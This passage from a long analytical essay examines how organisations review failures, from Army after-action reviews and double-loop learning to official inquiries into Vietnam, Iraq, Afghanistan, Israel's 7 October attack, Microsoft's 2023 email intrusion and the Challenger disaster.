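The company has improved every month, while attacks have more than doubled. If *s* is the success rate and *r* is the number of recruits that each raid creates, the number of attacks changes each month by 20 × (*r* − *s*). With *r* at 1, even a perfect success rate would only stop attacks from rising, so no improvement in how soldiers conduct raids could reduce the number of attacks.

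The tactical lessons from the AARs still reduced the harm that the raid policy caused. If the success rate had stayed at 40 per cent, there would have been 90 attacks in June instead of 74. But if the battalion had never ordered the raids, there would have been 30. The rising success rate may well have made the policy look better to headquarters.

If each raid created only 0.3 recruits, the raids would reduce attacks even at the January success rate, and every improvement would reduce them further. Whether to raid at all therefore depends on *r*, which nobody in the company is measuring.

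In a June AAR, the participants would establish that they had set out to capture a certain man at a certain house, work out why he escaped through the back, and agree to post two soldiers there next time. A sergeant might mention that there are more bombs on the roads than in January, but the facilitator has no task standard for that and would probably return to the raid. This is single-loop learning, which corrects actions to meet a fixed goal. Double-loop learning would mean questioning the raids themselves.

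Even if the soldiers pursued the sergeant's point, they could not tell whether the raids had caused the rise in attacks. Attacks might have risen because a new armed group had moved into the district. The soldiers would need to compare their district with a similar one where nobody was making raids, and a single company is unlikely to have that information.

### The training defence

A defender of the AAR could reply that the Army built it for training, where the narrow focus is an advantage. The introduction to the Army's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (Gurteen Knowledge Community) gives the purpose as helping soldiers meet or exceed the Army standard so that they can carry out their wartime missions. The mission in an exercise is there to give soldiers practice, so a platoon that spent its half-hour review debating whether a hill was worth taking would learn less about how to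 take it.

The Army still teaches the AAR mainly for this purpose. *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command* (U.S. Army, 2026) presents it as a primary tool for judging proficiency against task standards. Commanders can use the results to decide whether a unit has reached the planned level or needs to repeat the event.

By that measure, the AAR works well. The Army's first evaluations, in the 1970s, found the new exercises trained soldiers effectively, but the researchers did not test the AAR separately from the rest of the training. Two later meta-analyses looked specifically at debriefs. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with about 2,100 participants. On average, people and teams who held debriefs performed about 0.67 standard deviations better than those who did not. If performance follows a bell curve, the average performer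 with a debrief would do better than about 75 per cent of those without one.

In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies of after-action reviews, covering about 900 teams and 3,500 individuals, and found an average effect of about 0.79 standard deviations across several kinds of training outcome. That is a large effect for a method that takes little more than an hour of people's time.

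These outcomes measure how well people learn and perform a task, not whether people who hold debriefs become better at recognising that they have the wrong task. The meta-analyses would lead us to expect a gain like the raiding company's rise from 40 to 80 per cent, but that rise happened under a policy that was making the district more dangerous.

The training defence is therefore right about exercises but does not cover all the Army's current uses of the AAR. In its 2013 guide, the Army prescribes the same four parts for operations as for training, and in its 2025 circular it asks leaders to record lessons to improve task performance across the whole force. In combat, the decision to undertake a mission may itself be mistaken. Soldiers on operations have good reason to keep holding AARs, but their commanders need another way to find out whether the missions are achieving anything.

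### Reviewing the enemy's performance

Two officers have proposed extensions to the AAR through the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cavanaugh (2016) makes the simpler proposal in *The Enemy-Informed After Action Review*. He argues that soldiers focus too much on their own performance, but they win a war by being better than the enemy, even if they fall short of their own standards. He suggests running every AAR twice, once for the unit and once for the enemy, so that soldiers consider what the enemy did well and what it did better than them.

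The second review can change what a unit decides to fix. Suppose a company is slow to evacuate its wounded and poor at hiding its radio signals. A traditional AAR would list both faults. If the enemy is even slower at evacuation but very good at finding radios, Cavanaugh would have the company work on its signals first. His proposal compares the unit with its enemy instead of with doctrine, which removes one limit of the traditional AAR.

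The Army had already adopted part of this idea for training. In a formal AAR, the opposing commander explains his plan. Morrison and Meliza recount that in the 1980s a former observer-controller at the National Training Center stressed how much the opposing force could contribute, because its members know how the unit looked from the other side and how many casualties it inflicted. In a real war, soldiers have to guess at the enemy's account.

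Cavanaugh's method would help the raiding company only if its soldiers considered what the enemy was trying to achieve. If they compared only tactics, they would find that the insurgents were getting worse at escaping. If they imagined the insurgents' own review of the month, they might realise that an insurgent leader would gladly lose 16 men to gain 20. That guess would be a reason to investigate recruitment, but the company would still have its orders. Cavanaugh argues for the method but reports no trial of it.

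### Adding experiments and data

Captain James Long argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AARs suit familiar problems with known solutions but fail when a threat is new. He says senior leaders dominate the discussion and answer from experience that may not apply, while the junior soldiers who know what needs to change often get no chance to speak. Long recommends online surveys, wider use of data, small experiments and five-day "design sprints", in which a team defines a problem on Monday and tests a solution with users on Friday.

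An experiment could measure the effect of the raids. In an invented example, a brigade commander is responsible for two similar districts, each with 30 attacks in January, and suspends raids in one of them. After a month, the district with raids has 42 attacks and the other has 30. If attacks occur independently, a gap of 12 could easily arise by chance. By April the figures are 61 and 30, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. The commander would then have good evidence against the raids, if the districts really were alike.

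Only someone with authority over both districts could order this test. Long wants commanders to let subordinates experiment without seeking approval at every phase, but a captain who decided on his own to stop raiding would be disobeying an order. Long also wants the Army to question its assumptions, yet his training scheme still has the commander define the measures of success at the outset. If the commander chose the success rate of raids, a design sprint would probably produce better raids.

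The Army has made the most use of data. Bourke (2025), in *Updating the After-Action Review*, describes a tool he developed for a training centre in the Pacific. Observers send digital reports from the field, and charts of enemy losses, artillery effectiveness, supply shortfalls and medical evacuation times update within moments. Bourke expected all the Army's combat training centres to adopt it. Such a tool helps soldiers answer the question of what happened much better. In the raiding district, it would have shown the rising success rate sooner, but nothing about recruitment unless someone had decided to record it.

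Analysts can use data to inform higher-level decisions when they look beyond a single unit's tasks. CNA, a US research organisation, says this broader analysis led to measures in Afghanistan that made missions more successful and reduced civilian casualties. It also says the military made that effort only after years of failing to learn the lessons effectively.

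## When doctrine or strategy is the cause: evidence from wars

The invented infantry company got better at raiding every month, but its raids made the district more dangerous. Its soldiers were learning only how to carry out a policy that nobody in the company could change. Chris Argyris, who studied how people behave in organisations, and the philosopher Donald Schön gave the best-known account of why learning so often stops there. Reviews of real wars show what happens when somebody goes further and blames the doctrine or the strategy.

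### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Argyris and Schön (1978), in *Organizational Learning*, describe single-loop learning as correcting errors within an existing framework and double-loop learning as questioning the framework itself. Argyris's example was a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 69 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat corrects the temperature, but it has no way to check whether 69 degrees is the right setting. If a family's heating bills are too high because the house is warm all day while everyone is out, someone has to reconsider the setting, since servicing the thermostat will not help.

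A strategic cause requires double-loop learning, because the fault lies in the aim or in an assumption that everyone has been working from. Organisations do not always need this kind of learning. If a boiler is broken, for example, debating the ideal temperature only delays the repair.

Organisations find this difficult partly because of what Argyris called defensive routines, habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat but also keep them from finding out what caused it. *Action science and organizational learning* (Argyris, 1995) traces these routines to theories that people hold about how to act, often without noticing. Managers may sincerely say that they welcome criticism and still steer meetings away from it. To show the difference, Argyris asked them to write down a difficult conversation in one column and what they had thought but not said in another.

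Suppose a general tells his staff to report candidly on a campaign, then adds that headquarters needs to see progress. The staff officers notice that the two requests conflict, but pointing this out would imply that the general does not want the truth. They therefore act as if the requests were consistent and leave their doubts out of the report. The general cannot end this silence by cancelling an order, because nobody gave one. If a visitor asks whether any subject is off limits, the officers say no, because saying yes would mean explaining which one.

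Argyris wanted outside researchers to help people see the theories they were acting on, test them and change their behaviour. His evidence came largely from managers he taught and organisations he advised. It explains well how intelligent and honest people can leave an assumption unchallenged, but it does not show how often they do.

### Vietnam: three explanations

Robert Komer ran the American pacification programme in Vietnam, which tried to protect villagers and win their support for the South Vietnamese government. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a 1972 study for the RAND Corporation, he argued that officials in Washington had realised early that the war was as much political as military. The Army nevertheless fought the kind of war it had trained and equipped itself for, with large units and heavy firepower, and civilian agencies also kept to their usual work. The main causes he gave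 are at levels 3 and 4. He had an interest in this conclusion because he thought the generals had neglected his programme.

Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer, focused on doctrine in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He described an "Army Concept", a shared belief that wars are conventional and that a commander should use heavy firepower to save his soldiers' lives. Commanders looked for big battles and measured progress by counting enemy dead. Krepinevich preferred a small Marine Corps experiment in which squads lived in villages alongside local militiamen. He also cited a 1966 study, done for the Army's own chief of staff, that recommended giving priority to the villages. The historian Andrew Birtle has since argued that the study team also wanted large operations against the enemy's regular units, so its members may have disagreed with the commanders less than Krepinevich thought.

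Colonel Harry Summers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On Strategy* (1982). He recalls telling a North Vietnamese colonel in Hanoi in 1975 that the Americans had never lost to them on the battlefield. The colonel replied that this might be so, but it was irrelevant. Summers thought the guerrillas in the South were a distraction from the real enemy, North Vietnam's regular army. He argued that American troops should have blocked that army's routes into the South and left the villages to the South Vietnamese. He blamed political leaders for going to war without a declaration or the public's commitment, and generals for failing to insist on a clear objective. These causes are at levels 4 and 5.

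Summers and Krepinevich disagree mainly about whether regular troops or guerrillas were the more important enemy. Summers's supporters can point out that South Vietnam fell in 1975 to regular divisions with tanks. Krepinevich's supporters can answer that guerrillas had brought the South Vietnamese government close to collapse before most of those divisions arrived, and that years of big, bloody battles had exhausted the American public's patience. The Army never tried either man's strategy on a large scale, so no result can settle the disagreement.

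None of the three thought that fighting the same battles more skilfully would have won the war, but they disagreed about which causes above the tactical level were to blame. Such disagreements are hard to settle because the United States fought in Vietnam only once, so investigators can't test an explanation repeatedly as they could a suspect valve. Each explanation also depends on a long chain of inference about what the enemy, the public and an allied government would have done under another strategy.

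An institution can then choose the explanation that suits it. After Vietnam, the Army focused on preparing for a conventional war in Europe, and Summers's book gave officers a reason to think this was the right lesson. When an insurgency grew in Iraq, many officers turned to Krepinevich's explanation. In December 2006, the Army and Marine Corps issued a new manual on counterinsurgency, the fight against an armed rebellion among a civilian population.

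### Iraq and Afghanistan: what official reviewers found

Three official reviews of the later wars put causes at level 4. *Decade of War* (2012) draws on 46 earlier studies by the same analysts, who worked for the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American officer. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019) is a history of more than 1,300 pages that the Army's chief of staff commissioned in 2013. *What We Need to Learn* (2021) sums up the lessons drawn by staff of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office that Congress created in 2008 to oversee spending on rebuilding the country.

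The table sorts some of their main findings by cause level. The organisation under review is the armed forces in the first two cases and the agencies responsible for reconstruction in the third.

| Level | *Decade of War* | The Army's Iraq study | SIGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Units misread local politics and were slow to answer enemy propaganda | Guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib | Insecurity kept officials away from the projects they were funding |
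| 3 | Special forces, regular forces and civilian agencies coordinated poorly | Commanders had too few troops, and detention policy failed to keep insurgents out of the fight | Staff turned over quickly, and officials were under pressure to spend quickly |
| 4 | Doctrine, training and equipment suited conventional war | Leaders assumed that the war would be short and that Iraqi forces could soon take over | Agencies had no coherent strategy, set unrealistic deadlines and built institutions that Afghans could not sustain |
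| 5 | Allies had conflicting national interests | Iran and Syria helped armed groups | Politicians wanted quick, visible results |

These reviewers criticised strategy, including in the two reviews from inside the armed forces. The Iraq study's editors described capable leaders making a long series of decisions that seemed reasonable at the time but rested on assumptions that proved wrong. Retraining those leaders without correcting their assumptions would have made little difference.

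But the criticism came late. The Army published its Iraq study more than seven years after American troops left in 2011. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that the finished volumes had stalled inside the Army, partly because of concern about senior officers' reputations. *Decade of War* appeared after the Iraq war had ended but early enough to use in Afghanistan.

All three reviews also largely omitted the question of whether the United States should have fought these wars at all. SIGAR's staff could question how agencies planned reconstruction, but their remit did not cover combat. On 3 December 2025 they published a tally of money lost and saved, with reflections based on new interviews with senior officials, according to HSToday's *SIGAR Issues Final Report on Two Decades of U.S. Reconstruction Efforts*. They put reconstruction spending up to mid-2021 at $144.7 billion, more than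 the Marshall Plan in real terms, according to *US Watchdog Rips Failed Nation-Building Effort in Afghanistan in Its Final Report* (2025). SIGAR was due to close at the end of January 2026.

Congress has given the wider question to the 16-member Afghanistan War Commission, which is to examine the government's main strategic, diplomatic and operational decisions, including its most senior policy deliberations. The commission's 2025 interim report listed themes such as the gap between strategy made at the top and conditions on the ground, and changes in American aims during the war. *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Congress had granted another year. The final report is now due in August 2027, six years after the war ended.

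### Faster raids in Afghanistan

The raiding company had a real counterpart. Schroden (2026) spent 13 years analysing the war in Afghanistan as it happened. In *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars*, he describes a cycle in which American forces found a target, raided or bombed it, and used what they learned to find more. In Iraq and Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal's counterterrorism task force went from several raids and strikes a week to ten or more a night. Drones, sensors and computing improved, and the military changed its habits so that intelligence officers and raiding units worked closely together.

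Schroden's account is that this largely succeeded against al-Qaeda, a small, hierarchical and mostly foreign group that could not easily replace its leaders. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times larger, decentralised and entirely Afghan. American forces killed thousands of their commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more of their fighters, yet the group grew for almost the whole war. Public estimates of the share of raids and strikes that caught the intended person ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. At ten operations a night, that would mean between 180 and 1,800 misses a year. Some of the misses were raids on families with little or no connection to the insurgents.

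Commanders assumed that more captures and deaths would bring victory closer. Intelligence analysts concentrated on the enemy's networks, so they knew little about what the raids did to everyone else. In the invented district, nobody measured *r*, the number of recruits each raid created, and Schroden in effect makes the same complaint about Afghanistan.

Schroden concludes that the raids were counterproductive. The Taliban's growth alone does not establish this, because the group also had refuge in Pakistan and a corrupt Afghan government to campaign against. He accepts that a full explanation would include factors he does not discuss. His evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that killing fighters faster did not defeat the Taliban and commanders kept doing it anyway, which is enough to identify a failure of double-loop learning. He sees the same faith in lethal force in the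 American war against Iran in 2026 and wants Congress to set up a national commission on how the United States fights.

### Israel's army investigates 7 October

On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 252. The Israeli army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered internal inquiries in March 2024. He told commanders that their predecessors had decided against such an inquiry after the surprise attack of 1973 because it would be too hard, and that this decision had delayed learning by 40 or 50 years (IDF, *LTG Herzi Halevi*, 2025).

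The army first published a tactical inquiry into the fighting at Be'eri, one of the communities that Hamas attacked. It focused on the mistakes of troops there and did not explain why the army had left so few soldiers to defend the community. Senior officers later conceded that they should not have presented it without the wider inquiries into intelligence and top-level decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *No decisions regarding individual officers at this stage*.

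The wider findings came out in February 2025 and reached level 4. The army had assumed that Hamas neither wanted nor was preparing for a large war, according to the English summary in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). It had therefore relied on periodic operations to contain Hamas and wear it down. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) explains that officers believed their May 2021 operation had deterred Hamas and dealt with its tunnels. According to DW's report on the findings, Hamas was instead encouraged, because it had gained regional support without facing a major ground offensive.

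In JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7*, an army official said that over many years nobody had seriously discussed the question "What if we are wrong?" He was describing a lack of double-loop learning in an organisation that had held reviews after every round of fighting.

One of those reviews may have made matters worse. Meir Finkle, a reserve brigadier general, wrote in an army journal that the officers who investigated the 2021 operation had aimed to please the chief of staff at the time, Aviv Kochavi, and prove that it had succeeded. He said they feared that telling the truth would hurt their chances of promotion. Israel National News' *'Culture of lies'* reports his view that presenting the operation as a great success led the army to misjudge Hamas. If he is right, a defensive routine distorted the review that should have challenged the assumption. This is one officer's interpretation,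 and the investigators might describe their motives differently.

### The review of the reviews

Critics doubted that the army could investigate itself. Israel Hayom's *The verdict is clear the IDF failed* (2025) said that some investigators had served for years with the commanders they were examining, and that some had made decisions on the day. The army replied that units had always investigated their own operations. When Eyal Zamir replaced Halevi in March 2025, he asked a panel of former senior officers, led by retired major general Sami Turgeman, to judge the quality of the inquiries.

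Turgeman's panel examined 25 inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the panel graded ten inquiries green, meaning professional and complete, ten orange, and five red, meaning unsatisfactory. The orange inquiries had established the facts but had not identified what failed or what needed to change.

Particle.news' *IDF Expert Panel Faults Oct. 7 Probes, Triggers Rewrites and Reform Push* lists the inquiries into Gaza strategy and into decision-making on the night of 6–7 October as red, and the inquiry into intelligence on the eve of the attack as green. This list comes from an automated news summary and needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the army investigated its last-minute intelligence well, but not its strategy or its commanders' decisions that night.

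After its grading, the panel named six causes of its own, according to Israel National News. Only one is tactical, the poor decisions and deployment on the night of the attack. Two belong at level 4, the army's mistaken picture of Hamas and the lasting gap between the threats the army defined and the forces it kept ready to meet them. The other three belong at level 3. They are weak intelligence work, a flawed organisational culture, and a failure to act on a Hamas attack plan that the army called "Jericho Wall".

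The attack plan was the largest omission from the original inquiries. Israeli intelligence had obtained part of it in 2018 and the full version in 2022, but officers dismissed it as unrealistic. The panel concluded that the army had not lacked information, and that good analysis of what it held could have prompted an alert and a serious response. Officers who believed Hamas did not want a war had a reason to dismiss the plan. This is better evidence for a strategic cause than a general complaint about "misconception", because it links the assumption to a particular safeguard that failed.

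Zamir appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate how the army had handled the plan. Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* that Numa's team had two months and no authority to recommend dismissals. Israel National News notes that Zamir had himself seen the plan at an early stage, when he headed the command responsible for Gaza. Meanwhile, the defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered his ministry's comptroller to re-examine Turgeman's findings, which were themselves a review of earlier reviews. Zamir publicly rejected the re-examination.

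On 4 October 2026, the Israeli army declared its inquiries into the 7 October 2023 attack complete, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). IDF chief Eyal Zamir said the army was building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war and would spend 2027 investigating the war as a whole. He also honoured a warrant officer who had warned before the attack that Hamas was prepared for a large-scale assault.

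The army's new strategy is a level 4 correction, though not necessarily the right one. Zamir argues that Israel needs a larger army because the country is small and faces enemies on several fronts. Someone who blamed the failure on misread intelligence could reply that more soldiers would have helped little if their commanders still expected no attack. As in Vietnam, people who agree that the strategy failed can still draw different lessons about what should replace it.

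### Whether officers may judge the government's policy

None of these inquiries examined Israel's political leaders. The Jerusalem Post reports that Halevi's could begin only after the army dropped the idea of an external inquiry under Shaul Mofaz, a former chief of staff and defence minister, and accepted a mandate limited to serving officers. Turgeman's panel did not examine dealings between the army and the government, and Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* says that Numa's mandate also excluded politicians. Yet successive governments had approved the policy of containing Hamas. When army investigators concluded that it was wrong to manage a conflict with an enemy bent on Israel's destruction, they were criticising those governments without naming them.

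There is a serious argument that a military review respects the constitution by stopping short of judging government policy. In a democracy, elected leaders set the aims of a war and answer to voters for them, while officers advise and obey. An army that publicly blames the government's policy for a disaster uses the authority of an armed institution to take sides in a political dispute. Its officers also stand to gain from blaming the cabinet, because they then have less to explain about their own troops.

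The argument applies to verdicts on policy more than to facts. Officers can properly record what they understood the government's policy to be, what they advised and what answer they received. In a letter to commanders published by Israel National News, Zamir writes that in 2023 the chief of staff and the heads of military intelligence and its research division warned military and political leaders that Israel's enemies saw the country as weakened from within. He wants the government's handling of those warnings examined, and he also asks why the army, which had issued them, did not change its own deployments. An inquiry into only the government or only the army could answer just one of these questions.

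Zamir holds that if officers have no standing to judge the policy, someone outside the chain of command has to do it. He wrote that the army had investigated itself but that the failure was not the army's alone, and he called for an external commission like the one that followed the 1973 war.

That commission, under the judge Shimon Agranat, is an imperfect precedent. Its members placed most of the blame on senior officers and declined to rule on ministers' political responsibility, which they left to parliament and the public. An outside body may therefore also avoid judging politicians. Golda Meir still resigned as prime minister in 1974. The members of a later commission, however, held Benjamin Netanyahu personally responsible for a crowd crush that killed 45 people at Mount Meron in 2021, as Benson (2026) recalls in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*. A state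 commission's recommendations do not bind the government, so elected politicians still decide what to do about them.

The Center for Israel Education's *February 27, 2025* lists three findings that the army's 2025 inquiries share with the Agranat Commission's inquiry into the 1973 war: Israel underestimated its enemy, missed warnings, and combined poor readiness with strategic misjudgement. The resemblance is striking, but these categories are broad enough to fit almost any successful surprise attack.

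### The dispute over a state commission

Under Israeli law the government decides whether to create a state commission, and the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Netanyahu, who was prime minister on the day of the attack, has refused to create one. He argues that only part of the public would trust a commission chosen by the court, and proposed that the governing coalition and the opposition each choose half the members. The government would set the mandate, an arrangement he called normal, according to Vanguard's *Netanyahu vows independence of commission of inquiry into Oct 7* (2025). Yair Lapid, then leader of the opposition, objected that this would let the government control the witnesses and the agenda.

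Netanyahu's concern about trust has some basis. In Israel National News' *Bereaved parents hit back at Eisenkot over October 7 probe* (2026), some families of the dead accused supporters of a state commission of wanting a political result, and asked for a panel that both sides had agreed on. But polls have found that more than 70 per cent of Israelis want a commission independent of the government. His own proposal also had a serious weakness, because the government could have appointed every member of the body investigating its conduct if the opposition refused to take part, as it had promised to. A bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading in July 2026 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Ettinger, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*, 2026), but it did not lead to a committee.

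Netanyahu lost his majority in the election of 27 October 2026 and stayed on as caretaker. *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry* (Karmel, 2026) reports that on 25 November parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a bill to create a five-member state commission. The commissioners would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026, including whether Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza complied with international law. They would have to publish an interim report within a year. Miri Regev, a minister in Netanyahu's government, said the bill would target soldiers.

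JNS's *‘Change bloc’ advances bills reversing judicial reforms* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee moved the bill forward on 30 November. It needs three more readings. Gadi Eisenkot, who leads the parties behind it, has until the end of December to form a government. If he fails, Netanyahu may get the chance instead, along with control of the committee that decides which bills proceed.

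## Who commissions a review and what it may examine

Anyone who sets up a post-incident review has to decide five things: who chooses the reviewers, what they may examine, what evidence they can obtain, what protects the people who talk to them, and whether they must publish their findings. Israeli politicians are arguing over the first two for a commission on the 7 October attacks. The five choices are separate. A newspaper is independent and publishes what it finds but cannot demand documents, while a company's internal auditor may be able to read every document but still answers to the chief executive.

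### Five design choices

The remit sets the highest level of cause a review can examine. Suppose the directors of the hospital in the invented syringe case ask why a nurse mislabelled a syringe. Reviewers can answer fully without going above level 2. If the directors ask why patients receive the wrong drugs, reviewers can also examine the directors' own decision to have staff fill syringes by hand.

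Independence matters most at level 4, because the people who chose the strategy often appoint, pay and promote the reviewers. Reviewers who are independent of a company but not of its regulator can criticise the company's strategy freely, but have a reason to overlook bad regulation at level 5.

Tactical causes usually leave evidence at the scene, such as wreckage or recordings. Evidence of a strategic cause is more likely to be in budgets, minutes and private emails, which the organisation controls. Reviewers without the power to demand documents are therefore more likely to miss strategic causes than tactical ones.

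Protection from blame encourages people to speak, and it may matter even more for companies than for individuals. A company that admits a software fault is admitting to a mistake anyone might make, but if it admits that it chose to spend money on new features instead of security, it gives opposing lawyers evidence that it accepted the risk. Limits on the use of findings in court make it safer to admit a strategic cause, but they can also protect leaders who ought to lose their jobs.

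Publication lets outsiders check the findings and informs legislators and regulators, who must know about a level 5 cause before they can correct it. But reviewers who expect a large audience may write more cautiously, and witnesses may say less. A sponsor can reduce this problem by publishing the conclusions and keeping the testimony private.

### Two reviews of one intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code used to stamp the digital passes that let users in, and forged passes with it.

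Microsoft published its explanation, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, in September 2023. It starts with a crash in April 2021, when a signing system saved a snapshot of its memory. A software fault left the key in the snapshot, and automatic scans missed it. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account they had taken over. The key was for consumer accounts, but it also opened business email because developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked the key's type. Microsoft said it had fixed the fault, improved both its detection of keys in crash files and its scans of the less protected network, and updated the library and its documentation.

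The Cyber Safety Review Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts. In August 2023 the homeland security secretary asked it to assess the Microsoft intrusion and to review how cloud companies in general verify users' identities. The board interviewed 20 organisations and asked why a key issued in 2016 still worked in 2023. It found that Microsoft had replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. The company had automated the replacement of business keys but not consumer keys, and had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old.

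| Level | Microsoft, September 2023 | Cyber Safety Review Board, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A fault left the key in a crash file, scans missed it, and developers misunderstood a library | Email software accepted a consumer key for business accounts |
| 3 | The company had not updated the library and did not keep logs long enough | The company stopped replacing old keys, and let an engineer from a firm it had bought connect a compromised laptop |
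| 4 | None | Leaders gave security investment and risk management too low a priority, and the company charged extra for detailed logs |
| 5 | None | Federal security requirements did not consistently demand sound practice |

Microsoft's account of the theft was also partly a guess. The company soon realised it had no evidence that any crash file contained the key, and it told the board so in November 2023. It did not correct its post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had called the errors "not material", but the board disagreed because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the leak could not judge their own risk.

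The decision to stop replacing keys is a better-supported cause than the crash file, because an investigator can establish its effect without knowing how the hackers got the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule in 2021, it would have been useless in 2023.

The Cyber Safety Review Board went further and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan for reform, and that they consider holding back new features until security improved. The board had a comparison to support its conclusion, which matters because reviewers can blame "culture" automatically, as Reason warned about latent conditions. Google, Amazon and Oracle described safeguards that Microsoft lacked, and Google had rebuilt its identity systems after an attack in 2009. The board's wide remit made this comparison possible, since Microsoft's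 own investigators could hardly have questioned its competitors about their defences. However, the competitors had an interest in looking good, and part of the evidence for a poor culture, such as the late correction, concerns events after the intrusion. That evidence shows that a problem persisted but doesn't show that it let the hackers in.

Microsoft's post was meant to tell customers how the key might have leaked, and the company announced a wider security programme in November 2023, so it would be unfair to treat the post as a full record of what Microsoft learned. But customers could read only what the company published, which contained no mention of any decision by senior managers.

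### The board's powers and its dismissal

The cyber board was independent of Microsoft, but according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, it could not compel anyone to give evidence. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could assign it an incident. Microsoft cooperated, and the board thanked it. But when reviewers asked in writing about correcting the inaccurate post, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose confidential communications with its lawyers.

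The board also depended on the sitting administration, which could dismiss its members without asking Congress because an executive order had created it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including this one. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals ended the board's investigation, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, into the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by another group linked to China.

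The board's seats were still empty in November 2026. In May 2025, four senators had asked the department to re-establish it (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of its structure first, because nothing prevented conflicts of interest. His concern was reasonable, since a board that includes people from private companies may be independent of the company under review but not of its competitors.

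Congress has two proposals for a successor, both covering AI as well as cybersecurity. A bill introduced on 17 November 2026 would put a new board inside CISA. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects this bill with a series of outages. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September, would create an independent board with subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence. CISA helps to defend government networks and took part in the response to the 2023 intrusion, so a board inside the agency might have to judge its own parent organisation. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before 3 January 2027.

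Meanwhile, organisations mostly review themselves. After its email service failed for most of a day in November 2026, Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic and servers that were already offline. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is investigating a nationwide halt to departures together with the contractor whose router work may have triggered it. These explanations may be correct, but nobody outside the organisations involved has checked them. The old board might not have checked them either. Hanson notes that none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

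### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Six days later President Reagan created a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) summarises the commission's findings. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket, and warnings about the seal had not reached the senior managers who approved the launch. NASA had made a contractor prove that launching was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. A rising flight rate had also compressed training and left the programme short of spare parts.

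The Rogers Commission therefore examined much more than the broken part, and it told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources. But the commissioners wrote in the preface to their report that they did not think their mandate included a review of budgets. They did not address whether Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money for the flights they expected.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which NASA and its contractor came to accept the known damage to the seals. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow, analyse it and conclude that a margin of safety remains. The shuttle flies again and returns, so they come to expect that amount of damage. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with damage on previous flights instead of with the original design,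 and raise the limit again.

This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In Vaughan's account, managers reached a disastrous decision by following NASA's normal procedures for accepting risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Schedule pressure still mattered, but as part of what everyone took for granted.

A run of successful flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before the accident. Even if each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

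Vaughan's argument supports outside review even when nobody is hiding the truth. An engineer who has come to regard damaged seals as normal can answer every question honestly and never mention them as a problem. An outsider is more likely to compare the seals with the written requirement and ask why they do not meet it.

### How the Columbia board became independent

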